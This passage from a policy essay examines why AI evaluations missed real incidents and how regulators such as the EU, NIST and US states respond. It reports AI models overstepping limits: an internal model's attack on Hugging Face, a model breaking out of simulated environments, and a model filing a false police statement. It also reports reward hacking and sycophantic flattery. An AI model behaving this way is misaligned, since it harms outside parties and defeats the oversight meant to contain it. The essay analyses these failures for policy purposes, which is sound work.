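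### Models in use before release

A developer's staff may use a model for months before customers see it, and the developer may never release it. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was for OpenAI's internal research only, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A rule requiring a test before every release would not have covered it.

Internal use can also expose faults that tests miss. On 20 July, the day before it disclosed the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), about a model trained to work on long tasks. A small group of staff using the model had seen new kinds of failure that OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations hadn't caught. OpenAI suspended access and built new tests based on those failures.

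The best defence of internal use is that a model may have faults that only appear after days of real work, and it is better for a few engineers to find them than for millions of customers to. Developers can also test earlier, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

These reviews are internal, though, so a regulator learns about them only if the company chooses to report them or the law requires it to. California's SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The state still depends on the companies' own assessments, and a developer that doesn't notice an accident for seven months can't report it during that time.

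Specialists had warned in 2023 that a model could be dangerous before its release. Anthropic's first safety policy, published that September, said that merely having a powerful model carried risks, and gave the example of a model escaping on its own during internal use. In May, Shevlane and colleagues had recommended that testing start before training and continue throughout it. President Biden's executive order required companies to report their training plans, so the administration knew that a model could matter before anyone sold it.

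In the July commitments, companies promised testing before release, and most later rules kept release as the main checkpoint. Lack of legal power is a reasonable explanation for the White House's choice, but not for the European Union's, because the EU was writing a binding law and decided to exempt research.

### The EU's research exemption

The AI Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market or into service. The exemption is reasonable because product law normally applies to things that people can buy or use, and a university that trains a model to study it could hardly meet the duties of a company that sells one.

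The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The European Parliament's June 2023 version of the Act already had both the exemption and this limit, so lawmakers had considered tests that might affect the public. They seem to have been thinking of developers who deliberately test a product outside the laboratory. A model that leaves a closed test on its own is harder to classify.

MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reported the dispute in September. The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that regulators would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this didn't give companies legal certainty, and that the Act would need an update if the exemption did cover such accidents. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argued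 that the exemption can't create a "regulatory black hole" for an agent that has started operating in the real world.

Apollo Research reads the exemption as covering only the time before any deployment, inside or outside the company. On this reading, the Act would apply to a model that OpenAI's staff already used for their work, but might not apply to one that OpenAI had only tested. The distinction matters because Europe's rules may not cover the internal model that OpenAI blames, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

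The Philadelphia case seems to fall outside the exemption on both counts, because Haiku 4.5 had been on sale since 2025 and the test took place on live websites. But it would be a poor first case for the Commission, as the harm was small and the police force was American.

The Commission began with requests for information, which it had sent to more than 30 AI companies by early September, according to MLex. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents and that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. The questions covered outside evaluation, the monitoring of how people use models, and security, including whether models could break out of their environments.

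Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources thought the accidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

The EU's cybersecurity agency also began testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra in September. It had spent months trying to get access to Mythos 5, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. More testing will give Europe its own evidence about these models, but it won't show whether their developers can contain future models.

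In the United States, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and other states asked the company to preserve its documents. Some members of Congress worked on an "AI Kill Switch" bill.

### What happens after release

After a model is released, its developer changes it and its users find new uses for it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the chatbot began to flatter people and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that its tests had looked good and that users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version. A few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and launched the update anyway.

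Other problems come from users who hide what they are doing. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. The attackers split the work into small tasks that looked harmless and told Claude it was helping with defensive security tests. A test that asks a model to carry out a whole attack could miss these tactics. Anthropic found the campaign by monitoring accounts.

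Monitoring a model's use after release can catch what tests miss, but it finds misuse only after the misuse has started, and it requires a company to examine what its customers write. If a developer has published the model's weights, people can run the model on their own computers, where the developer cannot monitor how they use it.

There is also no agreed way to monitor AI systems after release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, which NIST published in March 2026, draws on workshops with practitioners and a review of research. It covers how well systems keep working, how people interact with them, their security and their wider effects on society. It describes a lack of trusted guidelines and standards. Records of what a system did are also often scattered across many computers, which makes failures hard to reconstruct.

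Policymakers knew about this gap. Biden's 2023 order named "post-deployment performance monitoring" as part of testing and evaluation, and governments at Bletchley agreed that testing should continue after release. *Frontier AI Regulation* had recommended the same thing that July. But officials lacked information, because the records belonged to the companies and the main US texts gave the government no general right to see them. Choosing familiar tests may have made the lack of monitoring easier to tolerate.

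### The product and its setting

A company tests a model, but people use it in a product that adds instructions, filters and tools. Any of these can make the product more or less dangerous than the model alone.

Anthropic ran its hacking tests without the filters it puts on the models it sells, to find out what the models themselves could do. It later found that Claude Fable 5's filters would have blocked the three main attacks. The tests were therefore a poor guide to what ordinary customers could do with Claude, though they did give fair warning of what the models could do without filters.

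The wording of the prompts also mattered. They told Claude that it had no internet access, which was false, instead of telling it not to use the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now advises testers to phrase such limits as instructions. When Anthropic replayed the Opus 4.7 case with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

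In the Philadelphia test, the instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. The model filled in a form with a false statement to the police. Almost any current model can fill in a form, so no capability threshold would have caught the problem, which arose from the setting.

There would be too many likely settings for Alder to test Heron in all of them. If customers can connect any three of 20 tools, there are 1,140 combinations, and varying the instructions would add more cases.

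The usual answer is to test for the worst case. Alder could give Heron the best tools available, remove its filters and assume that no customer will get it to do more. This works reasonably well for capabilities, because more help generally raises the score, but less well for behaviour, because there may be no single worst setting. A model that respects a firewall in one setting may still invent a witness statement in another. Regulators can partly address this by setting rules for particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, and leaving each user of the model to check its own system.

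NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's release, warned that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those that emerge in real use. NIST isn't a regulator, so it could only recommend the framework. At the May hearing, Montgomery of IBM asked Congress to regulate uses of AI instead of models, and the EU was already drafting a law on that principle. Congress had the power to pass a law but didn't agree on one.

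### Harms spread across society

Some harms don't appear in any single conversation. Heron passes a test when it writes a good report for a consultant. But if it writes reports for every consultancy, firms may stop hiring graduates, and nobody could tell that from reading the reports.

Finding such effects takes evidence that no examination of a language model could produce. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford studied payroll records covering millions of American workers. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work since late 2022. The study compared workers within the same firms to rule out some other explanations, but it can't show for certain that AI was the cause.

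Defenders of testing can fairly answer that nobody designed capability evaluations for this purpose, and that Shevlane and colleagues explicitly excluded such harms. Crash tests don't measure traffic jams either, and governments deal with those by other means.

In 2023, officials looked beyond testing for ways to address AI's social harms. Senators asked about jobs, and Biden's order required government economists to report on AI's effects on the labour market. The companies promised the White House they would prioritise research on bias, discrimination and privacy. These actions suggest that familiar tests had not hidden social harms from policymakers.

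The tests may still have affected which harms came with obligations. The order required red-team results only for dangers that testers could examine one model at a time. For the labour market, it called for studies. A government can require a test result from a company because the company can produce one, but effects on employment come from the decisions of thousands of firms and cannot be attributed to any one developer. The order probably treated these harms differently because of the kind of evidence available for each and the urgency of national security.

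### The company's own safety management

An outsider can learn more about OpenAI's management than about its models from the warnings before the Hugging Face attack. The company's monitoring tool worked, and the people on duty looked at the alert but let the test continue.

Part of the problem at Anthropic was that, in spring 2026, the company was producing training tasks for its models faster than its staff could check them. It froze changes for about a month in April, flagged more than 10% of the training environments then in use, and put them back only after repairs. Some were broken, and others rewarded cheating. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct automatic warnings as false alarms.

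Such faults can affect how a model behaves. Anthropic deliberately trained a model in 80 environments that made cheating possible. In tests, the model tended to break out of its simulated environment and attack simulated outside systems. None of the company's public models misbehaved to the same degree. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded agents in training for getting around obstacles in ways it hadn't intended.

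Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy that spring. By its own account, this effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. The company had focused on using tests to find danger and had paid less attention to the danger the tests themselves could create. In 2023, ARC had kept a person between the much weaker GPT-4 and the browser, which isn't practical with 1,200 agents.

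An auditor might have found some of these weaknesses, but not easily. OpenAI would have passed a checklist that asked whether it had monitoring and staff on call. Test results are at least harder to fake than a well-written procedure, which is one reason to keep them at the centre of regulation. METR suggests learning from failures instead. It wants companies to log cases in which agents clearly defy their developers' or users' intentions, and independent investigators to look for the causes of the worst ones.

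Officials knew that good management mattered, but the 2023 texts that covered it were all voluntary. NIST's framework treats the way an organisation is run as one of its four main subjects, and the July commitments covered insider threats and the protection of weights. The British government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, published in October, put testing alongside security controls, vulnerability reporting and monitoring for misuse.

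When Biden's order borrowed the field's definition of red-teaming, it dropped plans and organisations from the things to be examined for flaws. This is the best example of a familiar practice narrowing what a government looked for. But it is only a definition, and the same order required companies to report how they protected their model weights, so the omission doesn't show that the drafters had forgotten about the companies themselves.

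### Who has to prove what

A writer who advises ControlAI, a group that campaigns to ban superintelligent AI, thinks these gaps come from a more basic mistake. The writer argues that when experts disagree about whether a project could kill everyone, the developer should have to prove that it won't. In 2023 leading AI researchers warned that AI might cause human extinction, but they disagreed about how likely this was, when it might happen and how to prevent it.

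In the writer's view, evaluations reverse this because they rest on the assumption that a company may keep building and selling models until someone shows that a particular one is dangerous. A charity or a government institute usually does the searching, so the public pays for it and bears the risk if it finds nothing. Evaluators admit that they can't establish that a model is safe. The writer argues that their work would make sense if the law prohibited dangerous models, but there was no such law, and testing drew money and talented people away from the campaign for one.

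One reply is that campaigners need tests to get the law passed. Legislators are reluctant to pass a rule that nobody knows how to apply. They could create a powerful agency and let it work out the details, as with medicines, but that takes much more political support. If evaluators already exist, a law only has to make companies use them. A defender of evaluations also objected that regulation does exist, citing the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The defender said evaluators' work helped to get such laws passed and taken seriously.

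The same defender pointed to the history of American drug regulation, in which manufacturers could once sell almost anything, the Food and Drug Administration gained its powers gradually, and public anger over a disaster brought the decisive change in 1962. This history supports the reply only in part. Congress first required evidence of safety in 1938, after a medicine killed more than 100 people, and added evidence of effectiveness in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects abroad. Earlier groundwork helped, but each time Congress placed the burden of proof on manufacturers only after many people had been harmed.

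Another participant in the debate worried that when a tester truthfully tells a minister that a model can't yet help cause a catastrophe, the minister may become less concerned about the next model. There is no good evidence on how often this happens.

The writer is right about where most current rules put the burden of proof, but the same test can be used with the burden on either side. The choice matters when the result is unclear. If Heron fails in all 50 attempts to break into a network, Alder still can't rule out a success rate of 2%. Most current rules would let Alder release the model because nobody has shown that it is dangerous, whereas the rule that Stuart Russell proposed to the Senate in July 2023 would require Alder to wait until it had shown that the model is safe.

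Senators therefore can't have overlooked the case for putting the burden on developers, because they heard it in the year they adopted testing. Unlike the White House, they had the power to legislate, but they couldn't agree, and the companies' offer to test voluntarily gave them something to accept in the meantime. It is impossible to tell whether a law would have passed without that offer. The ControlAI writer assumes that effort spent on evaluations would otherwise have gone into a successful campaign, but the campaign for a pause failed despite thousands of signatures.

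Developers have since taken on some of the burden of showing that a model is safe to release. The EU's Code of Practice makes them justify a release by criteria they set themselves, and OpenAI has introduced safety cases. But in both systems, the company still has much of the say over what counts as safe enough.

The accidents complicate both sides' arguments because they happened before release. Even a strict burden of proof would have made no difference at Hugging Face if it applied only when OpenAI wanted to sell the model. To cover accidents like that one, the law would have to require developers to show, before they train or test a model, that they can contain it.
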